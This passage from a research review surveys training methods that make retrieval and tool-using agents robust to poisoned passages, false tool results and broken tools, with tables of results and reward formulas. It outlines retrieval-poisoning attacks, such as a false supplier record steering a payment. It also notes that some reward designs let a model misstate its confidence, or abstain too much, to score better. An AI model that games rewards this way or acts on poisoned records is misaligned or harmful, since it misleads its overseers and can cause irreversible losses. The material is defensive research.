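$$\frac{0 + \lambda (G-k)/G}{\lambda \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

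Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of answers. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, this division cancels $\lambda$, the penalty for a wrong answer, so training favours abstention equally strongly whether $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 240. In groups that also contain right answers, $\lambda$ does not cancel completely, but with standard GRPO and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, agents were still abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. The researchers removed the division to keep the penalty's intended size.

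The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent. TrustRAG is an existing filter that groups similar passages and discards suspicious groups.

| Version | Switched, one false copy | Switched, eight false copies | Right answers, eight false copies | Abstained, evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.9 | 58.8 | 5.5 | 49.2 |
| Untrained, with TrustRAG | 35.4 | 22.8 | 9.4 | 48.0 |
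| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 35.2 | 67.7 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| EchoSpec | 14.3 | 28.9 | 16.7 | 37.6 |
| EchoSpec, with TrustRAG | 13.8 | 12.8 | 19.0 | 36.5 |

EchoSpec halved the damage from eight copies of a false page and cut the damage from a single copy by more than half. The filter alone did slightly better against eight copies and needed no training, but it helped little against a single copy, which has no near-duplicates for the filter to detect. Using both worked better than using either alone.

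The doubt the agents learned was only weakly selective. They abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing, but also on 27.8% when it was present. With eight false copies, they answered only one question in six correctly, though this was about three times as many as before training.

EchoSpec also teaches agents to believe the primary source. In one version of the collection, the researchers edited the original passage to state a different answer and rewarded the agent for giving that answer. Believing the primary source is sensible for facts that change, but an agent with this habit would pay account 7731, because the company's supplier file is the primary source for the account number.

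A smaller experiment found much less improvement. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption from Contaminated Retrieval*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on search results that mixed true evidence with misleading statements. The scoring deducted a full point for using the misleading statements and gave zero for an unnecessary refusal. The rate at which the model used misleading statements fell from 72.6% to 68.9% at best, a drop that could be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons. Unnecessary refusals stayed at around 1%.

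The 72.6% figure may overstate the problem, since about 85% of the untrained model's answers were correct and complete. The scoring counted a false phrase anywhere in the model's final turn, including its reasoning, unless a negation or a word such as "wrong" appeared nearby. A reward based on that rule could discourage a model from discussing a false claim even to reject it.

### Calibrated confidence

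Since the right threshold varies by action, a model might be more useful if it reported how likely it was to be wrong and left the harness to apply the threshold. This requires the model to be calibrated, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that tools can make calibration better or worse. They compared Qwen2.5-3B's confidence on questions it got wrong in every set-up, so lower confidence is better.

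| Task and tool | No tool | Tool, no further training | Tool, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (NQ), web search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Multi-page questions (HotpotQA), web search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500), code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and training it to search made this worse. Running code had the opposite effect. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to search returning noisy text while a program gives a definite result. But their code tool worked properly. Yang and colleagues' broken executor gave equally definite results, and models often adopted them.

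To correct the overconfidence, Xuan and colleagues rewarded the stated confidence $q$ as well as the answer. A common approach subtracts a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{right}] - w\,\big(q - \mathbb{1}[\text{right}]\big)^2$$

If $w = 1$, a right answer with zero confidence and a wrong answer with zero confidence both earn nothing, so a model can settle for being honestly wrong. Their alternative keeps the two apart:

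$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) & \text{if right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

Now even the least confident right answer earns 1, and no wrong answer earns more than 0. For a model that is right with probability $r$, the confidence that maximises the expected reward is

$$q = \frac{r\beta_1}{r\beta_1 + (1-r)\beta_2}$$

This equals $r$ only if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. If the two weights differ, the model can increase its reward by overstating or understating its confidence.

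Across three small models, this kind of training reduced calibration error by up to 68%, and the second reward kept accuracy competitive with that of models trained for accuracy alone. The models also became better at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones by confidence, which simply lowering every confidence score would not achieve. The improvement carried over from a local copy of Wikipedia to live web search.

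The search results in these experiments were noisy, but nobody had falsified them. A model calibrated under those conditions would probably be overconfident during an attack, because clean-looking results would be false more often. The payment of 48,000 also requires more precision than these experiments tested. The harness would need to distinguish 99.5% confidence from 99.7%, and checking whether a model can do that takes thousands of examples.

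### From broken tools to false ones

Much of the work on training models to handle unreliable tools has dealt with visible failures. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on more than 50,000 runs in which a tool timed out, returned an error or sent malformed output, and GPT-5 wrote the recovery steps. When a trained model encountered an error at runtime, the system also looked up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and applied that failure's remedy.

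Gemma-3-12B recovered from 89.7% of failures, up from 23.8%. The same model trained on an older collection of successful runs recovered from only 32.8%, so practice with working tools does little to prepare an agent for broken ones. Removing the lookup reduced the trained agent's recovery rate to 61.4%. GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the recovery steps and graded the results, so the agents may have partly learned behavior that GPT-5 rates highly.

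PALADIN's lookup needs an error to match, such as a timeout, and a supplier record with the wrong account number doesn't produce one. Two studies from 2026 also deal mainly with failures the agent can see. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tools return "unavailable" messages at random, and found that training tolerated low failure rates but became slower and less stable at 10%. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained a small model on altered tool descriptions and other faulty inputs. The model closed about 27% of its performance gap on runtime failures absent from its training, apparently because it had learned to keep retrying, which does not help when a record is persistently false.

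Researchers have begun training models on false tool results at a larger scale. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on simulated service tasks. The faults included misleading tool results as well as errors, truncated output and confusing behavior by users. Training began with clean tasks, and the share of attempts with faults rose, up to half, only once the model did nearly as well with faults as without. On noisy retail tasks, Qwen3-32B succeeded 31.1% of the time before training, 37.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 43.2% after training with faults.

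The extra 5.5 points are encouraging, but they cover all the faults together. The study's main measure, task success, doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting false results, or whether the model began to reject true ones.

### Irreversible actions

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training agents on false tool results in a setting where the agents' actions have consequences. The agents handled customer-service tasks for a simulated shop. About 40% of tool calls were liable to a fault, up to a limit per task, and some faults silently made the result incomplete, outdated or false. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning and gave it written guidance on recovering from each kind of fault. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when each fault occurred.

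| Fault | Untrained | With guidance | With guidance and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4 | 32.5 | 38.1 |
| Incomplete data | 20.6 | 29.1 | 33.6 |
| Outdated value | 28.9 | 31.6 | 37.0 |
| False value | 33.8 | 29.2 | 39.8 |

Guidance helped greatly with timeouts but seems to have slightly hurt performance on false values, where the agent had no error message to connect the guidance to. Training improved performance on false values by 10.5 points, nearly its largest gain on any fault. That estimate comes from a single training run, so it may not be repeatable.

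In some training tasks, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues blocked every route to success, so the agent should have stopped and passed the task to a person. They did not reward this, because an agent rewarded for stopping might stop too early. The reward also did not distinguish mistakes the shop could reverse from those it could not. An agent trained this way learns to finish tasks despite bad data, which is the wrong lesson when the only safe response is to hold a payment.

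None of these studies combines training on false returns with a separate penalty for irreversible harm, though others may. Such an experiment could give an agent the same doubtful record before each of two actions, such as drafting a payment and sending it, and penalize a mistake in the second far more heavily. It would also need true records that look doubtful, because otherwise the agent could score well by never sending anything.

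Even then, a penalty fixed during training would build one company's costs into the weights. A shop that can reverse its refunds and a bank that can't reverse its transfers may use the same model but need different thresholds. This is a reason to train the model to estimate the probability that a record is false. Each company's harness could then compare that estimate with the threshold $\mu/(\lambda+\mu)$ for each action.
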